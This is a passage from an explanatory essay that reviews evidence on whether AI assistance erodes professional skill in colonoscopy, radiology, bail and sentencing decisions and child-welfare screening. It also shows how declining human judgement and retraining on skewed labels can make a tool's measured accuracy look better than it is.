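A minority of trainees still became competent. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training, rehearsed with simulators and recordings, and found ways to operate with little supervision. Some urology residents, for example, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well, and so were more willing to let them operate and less able to notice their mistakes. Beane found that such workarounds contributed to overspecialisation and a shortage of experts, and he does not recommend copying them. The trainees who succeeded may also have been unusually able or determined, so the same methods might not work for everyone.

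More recent measurements suggest that senior trainees may get more practice than in Beane's example, which was 15 minutes in four hours, or about 6%. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* found that senior trainees performed 15% of the operation by one measure and 23% by another. However, these were lung operations, and junior trainees still did very little at the console.

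Giving beginners more of the work has drawbacks. Beane describes an investment bank where junior analysts gathered data for senior partners to interpret. One group did the analysis together instead, which took longer and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned how to value a company, and the group discovered that different software packages could produce valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

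### Endoscopists who trained with AI

The most encouraging evidence comes from colonoscopy. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) used past records to compare six endoscopists at one centre, three who had trained with software that highlights suspected polyps and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the comparison covered each endoscopist's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training.

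| Measure | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Patients with a serrated lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Time spent inspecting the bowel | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The differences in adenomas and serrated lesions were statistically significant, but the calculation compared 6,000 patients, and only six endoscopists had received the training. If the AI group happened to include better endoscopists, examining more patients would only give a more precise estimate of that existing difference in skill. Even if the three AI-trained endoscopists had the three highest detection rates, this would happen by luck 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three people out of six.

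The endoscopists also had different mentors, and trainees tend to find more adenomas under mentors who find many themselves. Nobody had recorded the endoscopists' detection rates during training, which can vary widely. In an earlier study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the alerts worked as immediate feedback. Even false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to look closely at the tissue to check them. This might have taught them to inspect the bowel more slowly, but inspection times were missing for 38% of the examinations. The explanation is plausible partly because trainees still had to do most of the work, steering the instrument and judging each mark. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced endoscopists showed no significant change after they stopped using AI, but they had all done at least 100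 colonoscopies before the study began.

### Learning to read images with AI

Residents can perform better with AI without learning anything. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Italy to score lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 images without AI, 50 with the option of seeing the software's score, and 50 with that score always visible. Agreement between residents, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 when the software's score was optional and 0.813 when it was always visible. The residents' errors also fell, judged against scores that five radiologists had agreed on. Agreement alone would not show this improvement, because it would also rise if everyone copied the same wrong answer.

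The residents resisted the software's large errors better than its moderate ones. When the software was wrong by 2 to 3 points, their errors grew about as fast as its own. Beyond 3 points, they mostly stopped following it, and their average error stayed just below 3. A resident who notices only glaring errors could still learn bad habits from smaller ones. Savardi and colleagues did not test the residents without AI afterwards, so the study cannot show whether they gained or lost skill.

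In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned dental students to an hour of training on X-rays of tooth decay, with or without AI markings. The next day, the 79 students who finished the study judged new X-rays without AI. Those who had trained with AI averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the others averaged 27.4.

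Both groups scored slightly lower after the session than before it, so this result does not show that AI training works as well as ordinary training. Alkattan and colleagues suggest that AI made the students more efficient, since the AI group finished the final test three minutes faster on average. But that group was already more than two minutes faster before training, which accounts for most of the difference.

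### Experiments outside medicine

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the randomised trial described earlier, in which 52 software engineers had 35 minutes to work with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant, which could write the correct code on request, averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The engineers without AI made more errors while coding, and the researchers think that fixing those errors helped them learn.

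The engineers with AI used it in several ways:

| How they used AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it do all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and did the coding themselves | 7 | 65% |

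The 12 engineers in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny and the engineers chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on fraction or reading problems for about 10 minutes, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

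| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. To avoid this, the second experiment first tested everyone without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In each experiment, extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in solved problems, so people who had used AI also gave more wrong answers.

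In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Those who chose not to use it were probably more capable or motivated to begin with, and similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

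### From ten minutes to years of training

These experiments assigned people at random, so they give stronger evidence that AI help can worsen unaided performance than the colonoscopy studies do. But they can't show how large the effect would be after years of professional training. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Their participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, while a resident has exams to pass and patients who depend on her. Small losses might add up over her training, or she might make up for them with later practice.

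Longer studies have to rely on people's own choices about AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, linking their records on a practice site that does not prevent AI use with their results in contests that ban it. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work on the site after learning very different amounts. Yao interprets the results as consistent with the contests admitting people who use AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who use it instead of practicing. Differences in ability or ambition could produce a similar pattern. Still, the study gives a reason to test trainees without AI, because their assisted work may not reveal what they have learned.

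### When AI can teach

AI could also give beginners more feedback than a busy supervisor can. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The results suggest that learning with software may be better than studying alone, but the study had too few residents to establish that software teaches as well as an expert.

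How the software gives help seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students like a tutor did less harm. The trial is stronger evidence than the comparison of people who chose to ask for hints or answers, and it supports having learners attempt a problem before they see the solution. The Italian residents also preferred to see the software's score after forming their own.

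The software also has to be accurate, and learners need enough cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of medical students. Training with AI helped students identify hip fractures, where they practised on 100 cases and the software looked for one kind of injury. It made no significant difference with chest X-rays, where they practised on only 15 cases and the software was less accurate because it looked for many conditions. Because the studies differed in both the software's accuracy and the number of cases, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

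Software could also choose cases to suit a beginner. For instance, a hospital could use it to give a trainee 200 ordinary mammograms, then gradually add unusual normal images and subtle cancers, all from old records with known outcomes. This would give her the routine images that triage takes away. She would record her own answer before seeing the software's marks or the diagnosis. If she trained only on such a set, she would still need practice with cancers as rare as they are in ordinary screening, because a teaching set with many cancers could make her too ready to recall women for further tests.

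## What is known about judges and child-welfare screeners

In most courts that use risk scores, a judge still decides every case, with the score as added information. The mix of cases judges see therefore stays much the same, so if the scores weaken judges' skill, the advice is the more likely cause.

### Where the scores come in

American courts use risk scores mainly at two points. One is the first appearance hearing, held soon after an arrest, where a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The judge also reads a police account of the arrest and may hear about the defendant's job and family.

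Courts also use scores at sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) counted 28 states that did so and at least seven more where some counties did. Most of the tools are checklists that add up points. *Judging Risk*, a set of studies of Virginia judges, notes that states have made these tools advisory, so judges may depart from them.

Workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score based on the family's public records when they decide whether a report needs an investigation. The highest scores require an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to override them.

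That threshold is closer to true screening because it takes a decision away from the call worker, though an investigator still looks at the family. A court screens cases if its rules release certain low-risk defendants before a judge sees them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants have a 10% risk of failure and the other 600 have a 35% risk (invented figures). Releasing the first group automatically would raise the average risk among the defendants the judge sees from 25% to 35%. The court could still learn how its cleared cases turned out, unlike a programme that clears mammograms, because it would see whether released defendants appeared for trial. A hotline that dismissed low-scoring reports unread would have less complete records than the court, since it might hear of later harm only if somebody called again.

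### Judges who used the score less over time

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk assessment in bail decisions since 2011. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that bail decisions changed at first, but the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) also reported that judges varied widely in how readily they released low-risk defendants.

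Stevenson and Doleac studied a checklist that Virginia courts adopted statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of them out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment.

The box influenced sentences. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Longer sentences for people with higher scores offset the shorter ones, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges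 did not find them useful. In the version of the paper they published in 2024, they likewise report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a more favourable study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which the recommendations markedly reduced jail time for low-risk offenders. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a recommendation can help the people who receive it while others get longer sentences. Only a comparison with sentencing before the tool would detect both effects.

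A score is unlikely to erode judges' skill if they stop paying attention to it. However, the Virginia results reflect lawyers' decisions as well as judges'. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions there came from guilty pleas, often after negotiations in which the lawyers already had the score, so some of the decline in its use may be due to prosecutors.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The first results cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year.

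| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a signed promise to return | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Asked for cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did next. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. They found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that using the score alone would have led to worse decisions.

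Because the same judge handled cases with and without the score, seeing it in one case could have affected the judge's decision in the next. Imai and colleagues tested for this by checking whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a score on the previous hearing date. They found no sign of such an effect (p = 0.71), but warned that their test could reliably detect only large ones. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. If the judge required cash bail in 25% of cases after a day without scores, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 48% after a day when every case had a score.

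Even a more powerful version of the test could have missed deskilling. The test covered effects from one hearing date to the next, but skill might fade over months. About half the cases had a score throughout the trial, so a slow decline would have affected decisions in cases with and without scores, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The test also measured only whether decisions became harsher or more lenient. It would have missed a judge who became worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones but released the same share of defendants.

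### Who improves on the score by overriding it

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in one American city and developed a way to compare judges with the algorithm that advised them, even though outcomes are missing for people who were detained. When judges overrode the recommendation, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

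These figures do not show that 90% of judges have lost their skill, because the study did not measure the judges before they had the algorithm and assessed them on the cases where they disagreed with it. A judge might do well across her whole caseload and still be wrong in most of those disagreements. The results do suggest that frequently overriding the algorithm is poor evidence of good judgement.

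Hotline workers did better in one natural experiment, when a technical fault made some of the Allegheny County tool's scores wrong. Workers could not see which scores were affected, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that they were more likely to override the wrong ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed that the score did not fit the caller's account or the family's records.

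This is good evidence, from real decisions rather than a laboratory, that people can keep using their own judgement beside a score. But it covers one workforce at one time. Workers who learned to screen calls before the tool arrived would have had their own sense of what a dangerous report looks like. The study cannot show whether they would still catch such errors after ten years with the tool, or whether workers who had always screened calls with a score would catch them at all.

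### The case for judicial deskilling

A score might erode a judge's skill by reducing how often she has to reason through a case. In Virginia, judges must give written reasons when they sentence outside the state's guidelines, but not when they stay within them, as they do in about 80% of cases. A recommended alternative and the ordinary sentence it would replace both count as within the guidelines, so a judge can accept or reject the recommendation without explaining herself. If she accepted most recommendations, she would get little practice at setting out why one person should go to prison and another should not. This mechanism is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with pilots and accountants who lost practice.

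Scores can also protect judges from blame. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, but few people will ever notice if she detains a defendant unnecessarily, an imbalance that judges described to Stevenson and Doleac. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that low scores may have protected judges politically when they were lenient.

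Stronger evidence comes from Kentucky, where Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Better information about the defendant cannot explain that, but Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. A judge who defers for this reason may stop weighing the evidence closely, because close attention could lead her to disagree with the recommendation and expose her to blame.

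She would then have trouble noticing any decline. If her judgement became too harsh, she could not tell from her own cases, because she gets almost no feedback on the people she detains. Bail judges had this problem before risk scores existed.

### The case against it

Judges have kept a good deal of discretion. They declined more than half of Virginia's recommendations for alternative punishment, and they departed from the checklist's scores in a consistent way. The checklist gives age a lot of weight because young people reoffend more. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. Judges were applying a long-standing view that young people are less to blame for what they do, which makes it unlikely that they were simply deferring to the checklist.

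Judges' deference to algorithms can also rise and fall quickly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. Judges who had forgotten how to decide for themselves would probably not recover within weeks, so fear of blame seems a better explanation than lost ability.

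Judges in advisory systems also still see the full range of cases, and in contested hearings the lawyers on each side give them arguments to weigh. Endoscopists have no similar adversarial process to alert them to a growth they have missed. Current evidence therefore better supports the explanation that judges defer to avoid blame than that they have lost skill. This matters because judges who defer out of caution, unlike those who have lost the skill, could still decide well if the court removed the score.

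### Why nobody can simply test the judges

None of these court and hotline studies measures how well people decide without a score after years of using one. The Dane County judge decided half the cases without a score but was still seeing scores in the other half. A court could estimate the skilling effect by withdrawing its tool and comparing its judges with colleagues who never had one, but it would also have to define a good decision.

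No test can show whether a sentence was right, whereas a biopsy can usually show whether a radiologist was. Suppose that a judge sent 30 of every 100 young, high-scoring defendants to prison before a tool arrived, and sends 45 after the tool has been used for ten years and then removed (invented figures). She may have improved if the purpose of the sentence is to prevent crime, but she has become worse if young people deserve leniency because they are less culpable. Similarly, Stevenson and Doleac say that earlier research may have counted such leniency as prediction errors and so overstated how often judges get risk wrong.

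Bail decisions have narrower aims, but these also vary by state. Imai and colleagues note that some states tell judges to consider both the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, while New York's statute concerned only the first. Detaining someone who is likely to reoffend but certain to appear in court could therefore be right in those states and wrong under New York's statute. Even when people agree on the aims, someone has to decide how many unnecessary detentions to accept to prevent one crime. In the Dane County data, the PSA's recommendations looked too severe unless preventing a new crime was given heavy weight.

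It is also difficult that nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information the judges had. This makes it more reasonable to assume that release decisions did not depend on anything hidden from the researchers. Under that assumption, they can estimate how a judge alone, a judge with the score and the score alone would each perform. They must still decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake.

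Small losses of skill would also be hard to distinguish from chance. Future crime is so hard to predict that, in Virginia, even a model built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. If worse judgement raised the share of defendants reconvicted within three years from 14% to 16%, a study would need about 5,000 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Most judges could not supply nearly that many.

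Researchers could test how well people spot faulty scores, a narrower skill that has right answers. A score based on somebody else's criminal record is wrong whatever one thinks about punishment, and so is a hotline score produced by a technical fault. A court could put such errors into practice files and count how many its judges catch, then repeat the test over several years and include judges who have never used a score. The test would measure only part of what judges do, but if they caught fewer errors over time, the decline would be hard to explain as a difference in values.

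## How skewed data and weaker judgement can reinforce each other

Professionals who work with a tool also check it. When a radiologist finds a cancer that the software passed as normal, she helps the patient, corrects the label and exposes the software's error. If using the software has made her worse at finding such cancers and she misses this one, the patient goes untreated, the image is recorded as normal, and nobody counts the mistake. Developers may then train the next version on that record. Managers who see few mistakes may rely on the software more, which leaves her with less practice.

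### When weaker readers make a tool look better

In an illustrative example, people read every case with the tool's marks. The tool finds 80% of true positives. People confirm all of these and find a fraction $H$ of the rest. The recorded positives are then $0.80 + 0.20H$ of the true ones, and

$$
\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.20H}.
$$

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with cancer and the tool finds 80 of the cancers. With $H = 0.50$, readers find 10 of the other 20, so the hospital records 90 cancers and the tool appears to have found 80 of 90, or 89%. If the readers get worse and $H$ falls to 0.25, they find only 5, so the hospital records 85 and the tool appears to have found 94%. The tool's true sensitivity is still 80%, but the hospital now misses 15 cancers instead of 10.

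If nobody reads the cases the tool clears, $H$ is zero and the tool's measured sensitivity stays at 100% until follow-up finds the missed cancers. The table shows how much difference follow-up makes.

| Share of the tool's misses that people find | No follow-up | Follow-up finds half of the remaining cancers | Follow-up finds all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 84% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% | 86% | 80% |
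| 0% | 100% | 89% | 80% |

Training readers can mislead the hospital in the opposite direction, by making an unchanged tool look worse. If a course raised $H$ from 0.50 to 0.75, the tool's measured sensitivity without follow-up would fall from 89% to 84%. Comparisons between hospitals can mislead for the same reason. Software that actually finds 85% of cancers would score 92% at a hospital where readers catch half of its misses. The weaker software would score higher, at 94%, where readers catch only a quarter of its misses.

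Readers differ in how many of a tool's misses they catch. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared readers in Singapore and found that cancers the AI missed but the reader caught made up 20.7% of consultants' disagreements with the AI and 11.6% of junior residents'. Combined with the overall agreement rates, these shares imply about 3.3 catches per 100 readings for consultants and 2.2 for junior residents. The difference suggests that $H$ depends on experience, but it does not show that using AI lowers $H$.

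Disagreement with a tool can be a sign that the tool is wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. A single reader would be less reliable than such a majority. Radiologists also agreed with one another more when they used the software (0.74, compared with 0.52 without it, where 1 is perfect agreement). They may have read the images better, but a hospital that looks for errors by investigating disagreements would have fewer to investigate.

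### Monitoring that depends on the readers

Some monitoring systems already check AI tools against what professionals wrote. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry uses language models to extract findings from radiologists' reports, then compares the AI's results with this "surrogate ground truth". If the radiologist and the AI both missed a finding, the comparison would count as agreement. This follows from the method, but no one has documented it happening in the registry.

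*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that tracks changes in the scans and the AI's outputs, and how much people and the AI agree. The system uses these indirect measures because the true answers are often unavailable. Rising agreement could mean that the tool has improved or that the people reading the scans now defer to it more. A hospital would need independent answers to tell which. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) says most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to meaningfully evaluate the AI they use.

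A misleadingly high score matters most if it changes how the hospital works. Managers who see sensitivity rise from 89% to 94% might cut the number of readers or clear more cases, which would give the remaining readers less practice. Software could make a similar change automatically. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and gives more cases to the model when the expert seems less reliable. This could help when the expert is tired, but the paper warns that it can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong. If the expert's accuracy fell from lack of practice, giving her fewer cases could lower it further. The experiments used simulated experts whose skill did not depend on practice in this way.

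Worse labels can also weaken the next version of the tool. Suppose the tool has been missing cancers that appear as a faint distortion, and 40 of every 100 images with that distortion show cancer (invented figures). If readers catch half of those cancers, 20 of the 100 images are labelled as cancer, and a new model trained on those labels would estimate a 20% risk. If readers catch only a quarter, 10 images are labelled as cancer, and the estimate would be 10%. If the tool marks images with an estimated risk above 15%, the version trained on the better readers' labels would mark all the images with this distortion, and the other version would mark none.

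Testing the new version on other images from the same records would not reveal the problem. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment that put the same labelling errors into the training and validation data. The models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong.

### What people learn from a biased system

No study appears to have followed the whole loop in one workplace, in which a fall in unaided skill leads to worse labels, a tool retrained on those labels, and a further fall in skill. *Large Language Models and User Trust* (2024) describes such a loop in health care, but it is a conceptual paper without data. The evidence that clinicians' skill falls is disputed, and the evidence that wrong labels make a retrained clinical tool worse comes from simulations, including the one by Adam and colleagues. It is an inference that these effects would follow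 one another in a hospital and that managers would respond to a misleadingly high score by cutting human reading.

The closest experiment covers part of the loop, from people's labels to a tool and back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decide whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

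They then showed the network's answers to 50 new people. Each person gave an initial answer about a group of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, these people had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, their initial answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. When people saw other people's answers instead, there was no evidence that they learned a bias.

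Noisy labels seem to explain why the network exaggerated the original bias. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it called every group "more sad". In the combined loop, less skilled professionals may produce noisier labels, and a tool trained on them could turn a slight bias into a large one.

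The experiment stopped before a second round of training, so it did not test whether a network trained on the new participants' answers would be even worse. The participants were online volunteers, not professionals, and nobody tested how long the bias lasted. A bias towards answering "more sad" is also more like a shifted threshold than a loss of ability.

A good tool could have the opposite effect. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5. Better judgement would give developers better labels, so the same loop could improve both the people and the tool.

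### Retraining on a mixture of labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on a growing mixture of human labels and the model's own. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. If each model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most $\delta$, they proved that

$$
\text{total growth in bias} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta .
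$$

With half the new labels from people, the limit is $2\delta$. With a fifth from people, it is $5\delta$.

The results depended heavily on the first model. In one test, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy improved because it had more data. Another test used photographs of activities, about 70% of which were labelled female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. Within 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and to 95% when it supplied half.

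Taori and Hashimoto assume that human labels stay as good as they were at the start and that the mix of cases never changes. Deskilling would break the first assumption, and triage would break the second. Deference to the tool could also mean that fewer human labels are independent than the record shows. Suppose a record contains 50 labels from people and 50 from the tool, but 30 of the human labels repeat the tool's answer. If those 30 count as the tool's, only 20 are independent, and the limit rises from $2\delta$ to $5\delta$. This extends the result by analogy, since the researchers did not study readers who defer to a tool.

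Medical records may become less useful for training models if AI writes more of them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a language model on radiology reports, then trained each later version only on text from the one before. By the fourth round, the vocabulary had shrunk from about 12,000 words to 200, and a sample of the reports contained no masses, nodules or fractures. Across their experiments, models became more confident about text like their own but worse at handling real clinical notes, so they could have appeared to be improving under ordinary monitoring. This was a severe test because no person corrected anything between rounds. Mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety.

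### Models of declining skill and shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of people's effort and the shared knowledge that AI depends on. When someone works hard on her own problem, she also adds a little to that knowledge. Accurate AI advice lets her reach a good decision with less effort, so she adds less. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, the shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person acted sensibly at every step.

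This theoretical result comes from a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, and it depends on how people respond. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that collapse is unlikely if professional norms or institutional obligations keep effort high. A radiologist who must report on every image has such an obligation, but she may still not look carefully. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and do not overlap, so older people cannot pass on what they know. She argues that including them would change the model's main results on stability.

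*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models two cohorts in which people miss the practice that builds expertise because they defer to advice that is usually right. It describes the result as a shift of capability between cohorts, not an overall loss.

Other models predict a sudden fall in skill. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how human capability changes as people delegate work. If $C$ is capability, from 0 to 1 (the paper's own symbol is $H$), and $D$ is the share of work people delegate, then

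$$
\frac{dC}{dt} = \alpha\,(C+\varepsilon)(1-C)(1-D) - \beta\, C D .
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of learning, $\beta$ the rate of forgetting, and $\varepsilon$ a small ability to relearn from nothing. People delegate more when the tool is more capable than they are. Someone with almost no skill left relearns very slowly even if she does all the work herself, which was not the case in the practice model described earlier. In the simulations, human capability stayed above 0.80 while the tool's was below 0.80, but fell to 0.16 when the tool's reached 0.90.

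There is little evidence for these numbers. Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate for medicine to match the single before-and-after fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, so the match does not test the model, and they acknowledge that such fits have no degrees of freedom. They also hold the tool's capability fixed, so worse human labels never affect it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) likewise finds that more AI assistance lowers long-run skill and can lower productivity, but it assumes that assistance directly replaces effort, which makes the loss of skill almost automatic. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model possible gains as well as losses in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* and say that irreversible decline caused by AI remains a hypothesis.

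*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback through data alone, with no loss of skill. In the model, an AI system averages people's beliefs, people partly adopt the result, and the system updates on their new beliefs. If it updates too quickly, no robust way of weighting people's beliefs improves learning across a wide range of social networks. Slow updating can help, and so can separate systems trained on local or specialised information. The model concerns beliefs spreading through a population, so it gives only indirect support for retraining medical tools less often.

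### What weakens the loop

Outcomes that do not depend on the professional's opinion limit the damage. A biopsy can correct a false alarm, but it cannot correct a miss unless somebody suspects cancer. A cancer registry can add interval cancers and others diagnosed later, which brings the measured sensitivity closer to the figures in the right-hand column of the table. Courts record missed appearances whatever the judge thought, but only for people they released. The problem is harder for child-welfare agencies that train tools to predict whether a child will be removed from home, because their own staff help decide the outcome.

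New readers trained elsewhere may still notice what their colleagues miss. Suppose eight readers at a hospital catch 25% of the tool's misses, and two newcomers catch 50%. If all ten read equal numbers of cases, $H$ rises only to 0.30 and the tool's measured sensitivity falls from 94% to 93%. That change is small, but comparing readers with one another could reveal the problem. Newcomers would offer less protection if every training hospital used similar software.

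If developers never retrain the tool, worse local labels cannot damage it, though it may go out of date. The hospital could still overestimate the tool's sensitivity, and its readers could still lose skill.

A tool can also improve faster than people decline. In the original example, the tool and readers together found 90% of cancers. If $H$ fell from 0.50 to 0.25, the tool would have to find about 87% alone to keep the total at 90%. A tool that found 92% would raise the total to 94%, so patients would be better off while it was working, even though readers would be less able to manage without it. Developers could make such improvements by training the tool on biopsy results or on labels from other hospitals. But the hospital could not confirm the improvement from its own readers' labels alone. For example, a tool that finds 87% of cancers has a measured sensitivity of 93% when $H$ is 0.50,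 slightly below the 94% measured for the unimproved tool when $H$ is 0.25.

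## How to interrupt the loops

A hospital can't rely on its ordinary records to tell whether its tool is getting worse, because the tool and the people using it both helped produce those records. It needs people who can still judge cases well to judge some without the tool's influence.

### Recording what each person saw

The easiest step is to record how each label came about. In breast screening, "no cancer" could mean that a radiologist read the image before seeing any score, that she read it with the software's marks on the screen, or that software cleared it and nobody looked. A developer who treats these entries as equivalent will sometimes train a tool on its own output.

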